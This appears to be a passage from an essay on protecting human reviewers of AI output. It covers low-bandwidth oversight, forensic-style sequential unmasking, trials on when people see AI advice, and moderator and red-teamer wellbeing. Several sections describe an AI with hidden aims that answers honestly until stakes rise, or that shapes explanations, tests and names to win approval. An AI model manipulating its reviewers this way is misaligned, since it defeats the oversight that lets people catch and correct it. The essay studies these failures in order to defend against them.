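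The oracle also learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, 10,000 questions yield about 100 training examples, and people get no answer to those 100 questions. People must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The 2021 paper proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer. This variant requires the AI's model to represent the erasure correctly.

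The largest drawback is that software must be able to score the answer without help from anyone who has read it. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors try the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. In review, an AI might predict whether a three-day audit would find a serious fault in an agent's work. On a random 2% of requests, the organisation would hide the prediction and carry out the audit. On the rest, the reviewer would read the prediction and decide how closely to check the work. If the work is itself an argument, such as a research plan, it can still persuade the auditors even when the prediction is hidden.

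The argument also applies only to what training rewards. Removing the incentive to manipulate is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe to read, because a model trained this way might still have learned persuasive habits from human writing or acquired aims its developers didn't intend.

### Whether small pieces are enough for hard tasks

People use a lot of knowledge that they can't put into words, and much of it works only when they see a task whole. The standard example is translation. A fluent translator who sees a full sentence can pick up the tone and notice that a phrase is ambiguous, while a group in which nobody sees the full sentence might have to look words up in a dictionary. A commenter on Saunders's post raises a similar problem for the cat game. People can tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people without being able to explain the difference,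 so they would have no simpler claims to make.

Christiano accepts that the group would lose some abilities and calls the remaining overseer "impoverished". He hopes the group could recover those abilities by consulting outside sources, including human experts. It is an open question whether enough copies of the overseer could still reason about any subject. A critic doubts that outside sources would solve much, because they raise the original problem again. If the group learns from an expert in large chunks, an attack might already have corrupted the expert. Learning in small chunks would miss the knowledge that can't be split. The critic also expects an overseer who sees only fragments to take instructions too literally, because a reader without context often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous.

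This objection is serious when the reviewer is judging an argument. A reviewer who saw only one sentence of a safety assessment at a time would be hard to sway, but she could easily miss a contradiction between the first page and the last.

One commenter suggests having high-bandwidth overseers design the low-bandwidth system, since people may not be clever enough to design it alone. Another replies that if a message corrupts the designers, they might build the attack into their design and corrupt whoever inspects it. But the design work would expose far fewer people to far fewer inputs than running the whole system with high-bandwidth overseers, so the suggestion may reduce the risk without removing it.

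### Harm from the way pieces combine

Christiano's fourth premise seems to me the weakest, because a group can do harm without any member being corrupted. The *FAQ* describes a company that wants more revenue from YouTube. One group of agents sensibly proposes raising the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know why views matter, raises the figure by counting each view three times. Saunders describes a subtler case, in which an overseer splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Both questions look harmless, but together they produce an action that pursues a rough guess at the user's values as if it were exact, and nothing prompts the system to check with the user.

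Suppose a pipeline split the invoice request into small questions: whether the user has approved this auditor, whether the agent may send email, and whether the file is free of bank details. A different reviewer could correctly answer "yes" to each one, and the agent would still send the raw rows, because nobody asked whether the user had allowed that. Volunteers who saw the full log had trouble with violations that depended on several steps, and reviewers who each saw a fragment would probably do worse. Someone has to be responsible for the list of questions, and it shouldn't be the AI requesting approval. The *FAQ* itself lists as unsolved the problem of keeping a group's behaviour safe as its abilities grow.

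### One bit can carry a bad recommendation

Limiting bandwidth restricts how an AI can persuade, but it doesn't lower the stakes of the answer. If a reviewer asks whether a system is safe to release and does whatever the AI recommends, a one-bit answer is enough to cause a disaster. Each hidden preference in the coin-flip trial was also a single bit. The agent used many words to win the analysts over, but it wouldn't need to persuade a reviewer who had already learned to defer.

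Short answers could encourage the reviewer to defer to the AI. A "yes" gives the reviewer no reasoning to dispute, and if the AI's last 200 answers were right, checking the next one will feel like a waste of time. An AI with a hidden aim could answer correctly every time until a decision mattered. Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice to verify each answer before moving on is therefore more important than the exact number of bits. When nobody can verify the answer, the reviewer is better off using it to decide where to look than to decide whether to approve.

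### Whether anyone would use such a system

A safe overseer is of little use if developers abandon it for a faster or more capable one. Saunders reports that Christiano considered low-bandwidth oversight the most likely solution to attacks on the overseer, though he thought other methods might make high-bandwidth oversight secure. In a later discussion, an alignment researcher who had worked on a related scheme judged low-bandwidth overseers unlikely to be competitive and preferred to filter out strange inputs. Another participant recalled that Christiano was still evenly divided between the two kinds of overseer.

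Christiano guessed that the overhead of safety would shrink as a share of the total as systems grew, but he named translation among the few obstacles that might prove this wrong. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argues more broadly that his answers to separate objections can't all hold at once, and sees no "concrete setup" in which the whole scheme works.

These doubts concern an attempt to build a highly capable AI entirely out of small, safe judgments. A review pipeline can be much less ambitious, because it can use short answers for some questions and ordinary reading for others. An agent that sends hundreds of routine requests a day could fill in a fixed form, and software could check each field against the log. If a request still needs an explanation, one reviewer could read the explanation in full, and a colleague who sees only the form and the log could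 decide whether to approve the request.

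## Forensic laboratories that control what examiners see and when

Some forensic laboratories already divide work in much this way, with one person reading the whole case file and another judging the evidence without it. They do this because what examiners know about a case can change what they see. If an examiner hears that a suspect has confessed, a smudged fingerprint from the crime scene may start to look like the suspect's. The confession may be true, but the court then counts it twice, once as a confession and once as a fingerprint match that the confession helped to produce. An organisation makes the same mistake when a reviewer reads an AI's argument that some code is safe before checking the code, and it treats her agreement as separate evidence.

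### Examiners who reversed their own matches

The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror wanted to test whether fingerprint examiners would change a verdict if they saw the same prints in a different context. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain they wouldn't and urged Dror not to waste time on the experiment, but they ran it anyway.

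Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each examiner, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other experts, unaware of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner their own old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombing, implicating an innocent American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. The examiners had agreed months earlier to be tested at some unannounced time, so they took this for ordinary work. They had unlimited time and instructions to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

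Three of the five now said that the prints definitely did not match. A fourth said there was too little information to decide, and the fifth repeated the original verdict.

Five people is a very small sample, and no comparison group saw their old prints again without the story. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves for no obvious reason. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10% of the time. But if that were the only cause, at least four of the five examiners would change their conclusions in only about one in 2,200 such experiments.

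The size of the effect is less certain, because the story was about as misleading as possible. Examiners given more ordinary context, such as a confession or an alibi, changed 17% of their earlier judgments, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. In Dror's earlier experiments with students, emotional context affected their judgments only when the prints were ambiguous.

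Software can supply misleading context too. In the facial recognition study, participants compared an unknown culprit's face with three possible matches, all innocent. They judged a face to be more similar to the culprit's when it appeared with a high similarity score from the software, although the scores were random. In that task, 74% of participants identified one of the innocent people as the culprit.

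### Linear sequential unmasking

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information. For a fingerprint, it works like this:

1. The examiner studies the trace, which is the print from the crime scene, before seeing the suspect's print. She writes down its distinctive features.
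2. She records her judgment of the trace and how confident she is in it.
3. She receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. If the comparison leads her to revise her analysis of the trace, she logs the change and the reason. The procedure limits which changes she may make.

The first step prevents circular reasoning. An examiner who has the suspect's print beside her may notice a feature in it and then "find" the same feature in a smudge. The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that side-by-side comparison probably encouraged this in the Mayfield case. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach at least partly in response to that finding.

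In 2021, Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version for any kind of forensic work, including fields like pathology where there may be no suspect's sample to compare. It orders information by how strongly it pushes the examiner towards a conclusion, how objective it is, and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is worse. These are some of their suggested ratings, along with how a laboratory following their advice would treat each item:

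| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the examiner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | First |
| Suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 | After recording an analysis of the first print |
| Similarity rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 | After a first judgment of the candidates |
| Another examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 | Never |
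| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Never |

The database rankings resemble AI advice more closely than anything else in the table. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates before the examiner sees them. The examiner judges the candidates and only then sees how the software ranked them. If the rankings change her mind, she has to document and justify the change.

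### The case manager

Whoever decides what the examiner receives has to know what is in the file. Drawing on a 2019 report by William Thompson, CSAFE's *A Study on Improving Forensic Decision Making* describes a case manager model in which managers know the full context and examiners work without it. A case manager might read the police report, withhold the confession, and send the examiner the print with a note of the surface it came from. The manager also answers the detectives' calls, because even casual conversation with an investigator can reveal to the examiner what the police expect.

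A growing number of laboratories use some form of sequential unmasking, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues found few published accounts of how they do it. One comes from Costa Rica, where the national forensic laboratory introduced the method in the section that examines questioned documents, such as disputed signatures. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that the section combined it with training and blind proficiency tests, and that the section's results were to be a basis for extending it. *Science serving justice* mentions another group that built and adopted a tool for removing irrelevant case details.

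These procedures take staff time because a second analyst has to shuffle the database candidates and someone has to rate each item in the file. Judging by the published accounts, nobody has shown how many wrong identifications they prevent in real casework. This is hard to measure because laboratories seldom learn the truth about a case independently. Mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed such procedures, so if the procedures work less well than people assume, jurors may trust the results too much.

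### Whether changing the order is enough

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, defend the most direct test of ordering, an experiment in which 308 lay participants judged how likely a fictitious offender was to commit another crime. Participants used a standard scoring tool and learned the correct score. Some also read irrelevant details about the case, either before or after using the tool. Discouragingly, the details biased their final judgments equally in both positions, even though everyone had already seen the correct score.

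Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride replied that the expanded procedure would have excluded the irrelevant details altogether. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that psychological assessors often have little guidance on what is relevant, so irrelevant details will reach them in practice. Both points seem right to me. Delaying persuasive material protects less than withholding it, but withholding it requires someone to know in advance that the examiner won't need it.

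Examiners also object that context helps them, and sometimes it does. The type of crime is irrelevant to someone comparing fingerprints but matters a great deal to someone interpreting bloodstains. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants decided how people with a single gunshot wound had died. They relied more on context than on the autopsy, and when they saw the autopsy first, they revised their conclusions to fit the context. This may have been sensible, because a single wound often can't show whether a death was suicide or murder. Putting the physical evidence first helps only if that evidence can support a judgment by itself.

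### The same procedure for an AI's code

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make its nightly payroll run faster without changing anyone's pay. The agent submits 40 lines of changed code and an explanation. A case manager, either a person or a simple program, sends the reviewer the company's instruction, the changed code, and the results of tests that the company's own staff wrote. The manager holds back the explanation and any comments the agent added to the code.

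The reviewer notices that the new code removes a check for duplicate payments. She records "reject", her reason, and a confidence of 70%. She then reads the explanation, in which the agent argues that the check was redundant because the database already blocks duplicates. She opens the database settings to verify this. If they do block duplicates, she approves the change and logs the setting as her reason. If she can't find such a setting, the rejection stands, however good the explanation sounds. If she had read the explanation first, she might have accepted the missing check as routine cleanup.

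The rule about changes provides much of the protection here. A reviewer who could switch to "approve" just because the explanation was convincing would be in the same position as the analysts in the coin-flip trial, who often switched after taking a side. Because the rule requires her to cite something outside the AI's text, she can use the explanation only to decide where to look for evidence.

Reviewers could also adapt the evidence line-up, which *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes as a test where examiners must pick the right sample from among foils. If an agent recommends one of several methods, the reviewer could see all of them in random order, with no sign of which one the agent prefers.

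### Trials that varied when people saw the AI's advice

Earlier radiology studies found that radiologists who saw an AI's reading first shifted their own readings towards it. Recent trials partly support making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, but none used an AI that was trying to mislead professionals.

*First Impressions* is the study closest to the practice of inspecting the evidence first. Its 278 participants rated products on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description, and again after reading each of two other sources, an AI summary and a set of four customer reviews. The summary came before the reviews in half the conditions. In the study's model, the summary shifted attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

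Most of that difference came from negative summaries, whose effect fell from about 1.5 points when they came first to 0.6 when they came second. Positive summaries shifted attitudes by only 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively, perhaps because the seller's description had already made the products look good. An agent seeking approval would write something like the positive summaries, so the absolute benefit for reviewers could be small. Participants also gave a rating at every stage, whichever source came first, so the study can't separate the effect of recording a verdict from the effect of reading the evidence.

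A trial with doctors found that answering before seeing the AI's analysis gave no advantage in accuracy. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it only after giving their own answer scored 82%. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points against). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

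This result is weak evidence about whether doctors defer to bad advice. The AI scored 87% by itself, while doctors without it scored 75%, so a doctor who copied the AI would usually have gained. Designers of a review pipeline need to know how order affects people when the AI is wrong, which Everett and colleagues did not report. They did find that when doctors answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Answering first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

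Wrong advice can still sway experts who have already made their own judgment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong estimate overturned a correct judgment. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and its weight increased under time pressure. Every expert judged alone first, so the study did not test whether seeing the AI's estimate first would have been worse.

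A recorded first judgment also shows how far the AI moved someone. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a reviewer puts the risk of an action at 60%, the AI puts it at 20%, and the reviewer settles on 40%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is (40 − 60) ÷ (20 − 60), or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite older research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a 2022 study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. An organisation could track this weight for each reviewer, and investigate when it stays high on test cases where the AI is wrong.

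A reviewer's confidence is worth recording for a similar reason. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved reasoning puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, participants who had been more confident in their own were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). The analysis was exploratory, and confidence may partly reflect which puzzles were easy. Still, the result suggests that reviewers are most likely to abandon their low-confidence verdicts, so a pipeline could send those to a colleague before the reviewer reads the AI's explanation.

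Order also affects the AI. When doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues gave the AI their answers along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial, notes that the AI repeated the doctors' diagnoses despite an instruction to analyse the case before considering their input. A pipeline should therefore store the AI's explanation before the reviewer records a verdict, and should not show the AI that verdict. Otherwise an honest model may repeat the reviewer's mistakes, and a manipulative one could tailor its explanation to the reviewer's objection.

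### Where the comparison with forensics breaks down

A case manager protects the reviewer by reading the AI's text in her place. This is a reasonable trade in a forensic laboratory, because a confession may bias the manager but nobody wrote it to influence how the manager sorts the file. An AI, however, might write its explanation to influence the manager. A manager who came to believe the payroll check was redundant might decide that the reviewer didn't need to see its removal, and the reviewer would then make an honest judgment of incomplete evidence. A manager who serves ten reviewers also reads ten times as much AI text as any one of them would have.

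The manager should therefore have as little discretion as possible. For routine requests, a program can apply fixed rules, such as always sending the full code change and never sending the explanation first. When a person has to choose what to send, that person shouldn't also approve the action, and the reviewer should be able to request any record by name without going through the manager. The rules will sometimes withhold something useful. *Decision-making at the crime scene* raises a similar difficulty for crime scene investigators, because it is still unclear how they should put the expanded procedure into practice.

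The evidence is a harder problem with AI because a coding agent writes both the code and the explanation, whereas a burglar doesn't usually design a fingerprint to persuade an examiner. Removing the comments still leaves the names of variables and functions, and a name like `remove_redundant_check` implies that the check was unnecessary. The agent may also have written the tests or chosen which files to include. In that case, a reviewer who starts with the "trace" is already seeing the AI's case for approval, and it may anchor her more firmly because she believes it is raw evidence.

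Running the code helps because the names the agent gave its functions don't affect whether the program pays people twice. Logs from a recorder that the agent can't edit help for the same reason. When the output is an argument, such as a safety assessment, there may be no such evidence to examine. The nearest equivalent would be for the reviewer to write down, before opening the assessment, which tests she would want to see and what results would change her mind. She could then check the assessment against her list. A good argument could still persuade her that the list was wrong, but she would have to log the change.

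## Content moderators: psychological harm and altered images

A case manager who reads an AI's explanations so that ten reviewers don't have to is doing a small-scale version of content moderation. Moderators look at posts, pictures and videos that users or software have flagged, and decide whether they can stay online. Researchers have measured how this exposure affects moderators, and employers have tried to reduce the harm with shorter shifts, rotation and less detailed images. These safeguards were meant to reduce distress, so a designer who borrows them for AI review may not protect reviewers, who may be manipulated without feeling distressed.

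### The work and its risks

Moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). Some of the material is harmless spam, but some shows torture, killings or the sexual abuse of children.

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman who came to a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona after five years as a content moderator. For a year she had had daily panic attacks, nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen, and she was intensely afraid for her son's safety. She had no psychiatric history. Therapy and an antidepressant helped somewhat, but most of her symptoms persisted. Her doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

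One patient can't show how common such cases are, so researchers have turned to surveys. Spence and colleagues began with anonymous online surveys, including the one reported in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. In this early work, 34.6% of respondents had moderate to severe psychological distress and 27.4% had low wellbeing. But the response rate was unknown, and moderators traumatised by the job may have been more likely to respond.

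Spence and DeMarco's replication largely solved this problem by surveying one company that moderates content in the entertainment industry. About 200 moderators worked there, and 160 responded. They were younger than the earlier respondents, newer to the job, and mostly in Asia rather than Europe. On a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 28.8% had low wellbeing on a separate scale. For comparison, an older study found moderate to severe distress in 17.2% of students.

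The high response rate limits how wrong the distress figure can be. The rate for the whole company would be about 20% if none of the 40 or so moderators who didn't respond were in the moderate-to-severe range, and about 40% if all of them were. Self-selection therefore can't fully account for the distress at this company, though rates at other companies may be higher or lower.

### What the surveys can't show about cause and dose

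Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.7 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month, and about 9 points higher on a measure of secondary trauma that runs from 17 to 85. This suggests that more exposure does more harm.

However, the survey was cross-sectional (it measured everyone once), and it measured exposure by how often people reported seeing content they found distressing. Someone already anxious will find more of the same material distressing, so distress could raise reported exposure as well as result from it. The survey also missed anyone who had left because of the work, which would make the job look safer than it is.

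The same caution applies to coping styles. Problem-focused coping, such as planning what to do about a difficulty, was associated with lower distress, and avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking, with higher distress. Spence and DeMarco suggest training moderators in problem-focused coping. This may help, but people may also plan less and avoid more because they are unwell. The paper links emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from others, to lower distress in one place and higher distress in another, so those results are too inconsistent to use.

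Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, came closer to separating the effects of the job from the characteristics of the people who do it. They surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors, then compared 19 US moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who didn't expect to see disturbing content. The US participants also had clinical interviews, in which a trained assessor can ask what a symptom is about and how serious it is. Microsoft funded the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

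| US participants | Moderators (19) | Comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD in an interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Above the depression cut-off on a questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder in an interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression in an interview | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Hazardous drinking on a questionnaire | 10.5% | 38.5% |

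Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but only one met the criteria in an interview. Headlines based on questionnaires alone could therefore greatly overstate how many moderators have the disorder. The interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly more severe on average than the comparison group's, though both averages were low.

Gauthier and colleagues stress that moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators and no comparison workers had one. If three cases had fallen at random among the 45 participants, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time. Nobody had assessed the participants before they took the job, so the past depression may have begun before the job. The comparison workers also drank more, which suggests that customer support is stressful too. At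 Spence and DeMarco's company, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

Among the people Gauthier and colleagues studied, hours of distressing content per day did not predict symptoms. This seems to contradict Spence and DeMarco, but they compared people who saw such content daily with people who rarely did. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who mostly saw it for a few hours a day, perhaps because employers had capped their hours. When nearly everyone has similar exposure, a study can't show much about the effects of more.

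Frequent negative thoughts, such as "I am a failure", and avoidant coping were the best predictors of PTSD and depression symptoms three months later. A follow-up like this provides better evidence than a single survey, but depressed people have more negative thoughts, so the result may partly show that people who are unwell tend to stay unwell. In both groups, people who thought their employer took wellness seriously had fewer symptoms of depression.

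### An 18-month resilience programme without a control group

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, gives its content moderators paid time for sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system and talking to themselves more kindly. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) surveyed 311 of these moderators every six months for *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. All the researchers worked for TaskUs, though a separate team ran the sessions.

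The surveys ran for 18 months, but the researchers grouped the answers by time in the job. Participants averaged about two months' experience at the first measurement and nearly 14 at the last, so the study followed each person for about 11 months. Only 131 of the 311 had a third measurement. Some had not been in the job long enough, and others may have left the company or stopped answering.

Among those 131, secondary traumatic stress rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, which was not statistically significant. Burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0 and resilience fell from 35.7 to 34.9 out of 40, and both changes were significant. Trauma scores rose nearly as much as burnout scores, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a fall in trauma of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 2.7. Savio and colleagues call the trauma result a critical finding that underlines the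 programme's protective effect, but the study found little change and doesn't show whether the programme was the reason.

The averages also suggest that moderators with worse scores were more likely to drop out of the data. At the second survey, moderators who went on to take the third averaged 17.7 for burnout, while the published figures imply an average of about 19.4 for those who didn't. TaskUs screens applicants for psychological traits before hiring, so its moderators may cope better than most people would, with or without the programme.

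Savio and colleagues argue that a control group would have been unethical because it would have denied some employees a safety measure. This assumes that the programme works, which is what they needed to find out. A company could still give everybody support and compare two programmes, as they suggest, or start the programme in different offices at different times, in random order.

### Greyscale and blur

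A platform can also change what moderators see. Meta lets its moderators blur pictures or turn them grey, which should help because colour draws attention and arouses emotion, and a blurred wound is harder to make out.

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early tests gave mixed results. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) had working moderators review unaltered images for two weeks, then greyscale or blurred ones for two more. Greyscale increased positive feelings, blurring reduced them, and neither affected negative feelings. Moderators found the blur frustrating.

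Das and colleagues (2020) tested blurring on people acting as moderators. Those who could adjust the blur with a slider felt more positive afterwards than those who saw unaltered images, but those who saw a fixed blur did not. Besançon and colleagues (2020) found that most colour and artistic filters made surgical photographs less repulsive, but the viewers saw both versions and may have guessed which one they were supposed to dislike. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan's moderators also knew what the unaltered images were like, and may have expected the altered ones to be easier.

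Lewitzka and colleagues ran two experiments that avoided direct comparisons of this kind. In the first, they randomly assigned 309 online workers to see 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, in full colour, in greyscale or with a moderate blur. Participants used rules based on Facebook's to decide whether each image broke a rule and, if so, which one. They rated their mood and anxiety before and after. Then they spent five minutes reading science articles and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind uninvited. Such intrusive memories are a common symptom of PTSD and can help sustain it.

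The task made people more anxious and worsened their mood, and neither blur nor greyscale reduced these effects. Under the study's default statistical assumptions, the mood and anxiety results were roughly 17 to 25 times as likely if blur and greyscale had no effect as if they had one. Neither change reduced intrusive memories either. People who saw blurred images reported about 42% more of them than people who saw unaltered images, but the uncertainty range was 6% fewer to 112% more.

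In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own image format, as real moderators can. Most (255) chose ordinary images, often because they wanted to be accurate. The 110 who chose greyscale or blur had about as many intrusive memories as those who chose ordinary images, and a similar rise in anxiety. They also found the memories more distressing, perhaps because people who dislike graphic images are more likely to choose a weaker version. Even so, 68% of the greyscale users and 51% of the blur users said their choice had reduced the impact of the images.

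People may have filled in what they couldn't see. In the first experiment, the blur group rated their effort to imagine the missing details at 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 4. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

Accuracy hardly differed between formats, with participants identifying an average of 13.4 to 13.7 of 14 clear violations in each. This offers only limited reassurance, because the 14 images were ones on which at least 90% of earlier participants had agreed, and the researchers had set the blur at a level that still let people recognise what was in the pictures. They also excluded anyone who got more than three of the clear violations wrong. The accuracy score left out hard cases, such as a knife at someone's throat with no visible wound, where any loss of accuracy would be more likely to appear.

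The experiments used still images and single short sessions, and only about 6% of participants reported any moderation experience. The experiments also gave people one choice for the whole task, so an adjustable blur may still help. But the results are a strong reason not to assume that a less detailed image does less harm.

Imagining the same protection did no better. Some guides for journalists recommend picturing bulletproof glass between oneself and a disturbing image. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, tested this on 202 people with a similar task. Imagining the glass didn't reduce anxiety or the number of intrusive memories, though the memories were somewhat less vivid and unwanted. Forty of the 100 people who imagined the glass called it helpful. Their anxiety rose by 6.2 points on a scale from 6 to 24, compared with 3.7 points for the others.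 The most upset people may also have been the most eager to believe that something was protecting them.

People notice distress, yet participants in both studies misjudged whether a safeguard was reducing it. Manipulation is harder to notice, so an organisation that asks its reviewers whether they feel protected from a persuasive AI should expect even less accurate answers.

### People who label and attack AI models for a living

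AI companies have people do similar work on model outputs. Data labellers mark outputs as harmful or acceptable, often to train automatic filters. Red-teamers try to make a model produce something harmful so that its developer can fix the weakness. Some of these workers are employees, but many are contractors or crowdworkers who take small jobs online.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming carries a risk that ordinary moderation doesn't. Moderators look at what other people have made, but a red-teamer may have to write as a white supremacist would, get the model to respond in the same way, record the result and start again. People who take part in causing harm can suffer guilt and shame, which psychologists call moral injury when the act violates their deepest beliefs.

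Pendse and colleagues use a virtual reality experiment to answer the objection that the model isn't a person. Participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. The experiment shows that pretend harm can be stressful at the time, but not that it causes lasting illness. In interviews, red-teamers have described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt, whereas red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. This evidence isn't enough to estimate how many red-teamers become ill.

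In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) assessed 20 South Koreans before and after a single session of about two hours. The participants had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates are stereotyped as less able, and they tried to make language models express this prejudice. They used their own experience of discrimination to expose it, and came away with a greater sense of agency. But they also reported stress and thought more negatively about their own group. The study was small and had no comparison group. It also excluded applicants with certain trauma symptoms, so others might fare worse.

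It also points to a problem with letting people opt out. The people best able to recognise a subtle insult are often its targets, who are also the most likely to be hurt by it. If they all opt out, the remaining reviewers will miss more of these insults.

Reviewing harmful material tends to fall to people with little power to refuse it. One red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said managers gradually moved women into testing for AI-made pornography, work that men had mostly done before. Crowdworkers often get little or no warning before graphic material appears, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025).

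*Locating Risk* (2025) adds that as software takes over routine labelling, people are left with more of the complex and sensitive cases. The same could happen if a filter screens AI outputs for manipulation before people review them. If it removes the crude attempts, reviewers will see fewer manipulative outputs, but those will be subtler. Reviewers will also get less practice with easy examples, which could have kept them alert.

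### Compensation and limits on exposure

Psychiatry and the courts now treat this kind of harm as a risk of the job. Since 2013, the main American diagnostic manual has counted disturbing images as a possible cause of PTSD only if they were seen at work. McDonough and colleagues report that Meta paid $52 million to settle with moderators who had developed PTSD. Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish court that attributed a moderator's mental illness to the job.

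A settlement can give companies a reason to limit exposure without establishing how many hours are safe. Most limits seem to come from employers. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, international moderators averaged 3.0 hours of distressing material a day and US moderators averaged 4.7, although the most common answers were two and three hours. Hours didn't predict symptoms within this range, so the study can't show whether two hours is better than four. Its recommendation to limit daily exposure relies on wider research, in which more exposure to trauma at work is associated with more PTSD.

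*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) finds only a few recent studies of reviewers' wellbeing and little agreement on what to measure. An AI company setting limits for red-teamers today would have to borrow a limit from content moderation, then monitor its own staff's wellbeing to see whether that limit was low enough.

Pendse and colleagues point out that occupational safety law generally makes employers responsible for reducing hazards, instead of expecting workers to be tougher. The same principle makes sense for manipulation. If a company knows an AI can sway careful professionals, it shouldn't rely on reviewers' strength of character to prevent manipulation.

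### Using the same limits against manipulation

Limiting reviewers to a few hours a day would do little to protect them from a persuasive AI. In the trials with debaters, the conversations that shifted opinion had a median length of 14 minutes, so a reviewer with a four-hour limit could have 17 conversations of that length in a day. If the danger comes from one good argument, the limit has to apply to each decision rather than to the day.

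Daily limits are more useful against habits that build up over time. Anthropic's testers, for example, let more dangerous commands through as a session went on. A cap on approvals would address this more directly than a cap on hours, since one reviewer might face 50 prompts in 20 minutes and another might face the same number over a whole day.

Rotation spreads a fixed amount of disturbing material across more people, so each person sees less of it, but it doesn't make a persuasive document less persuasive. Rotation should help mainly when the AI's influence depends on long acquaintance with the reviewer, because a new reviewer hasn't grown attached to the AI, and the AI has less information about how she responds. She would lose part of this advantage if she had to read the whole earlier conversation to catch up.

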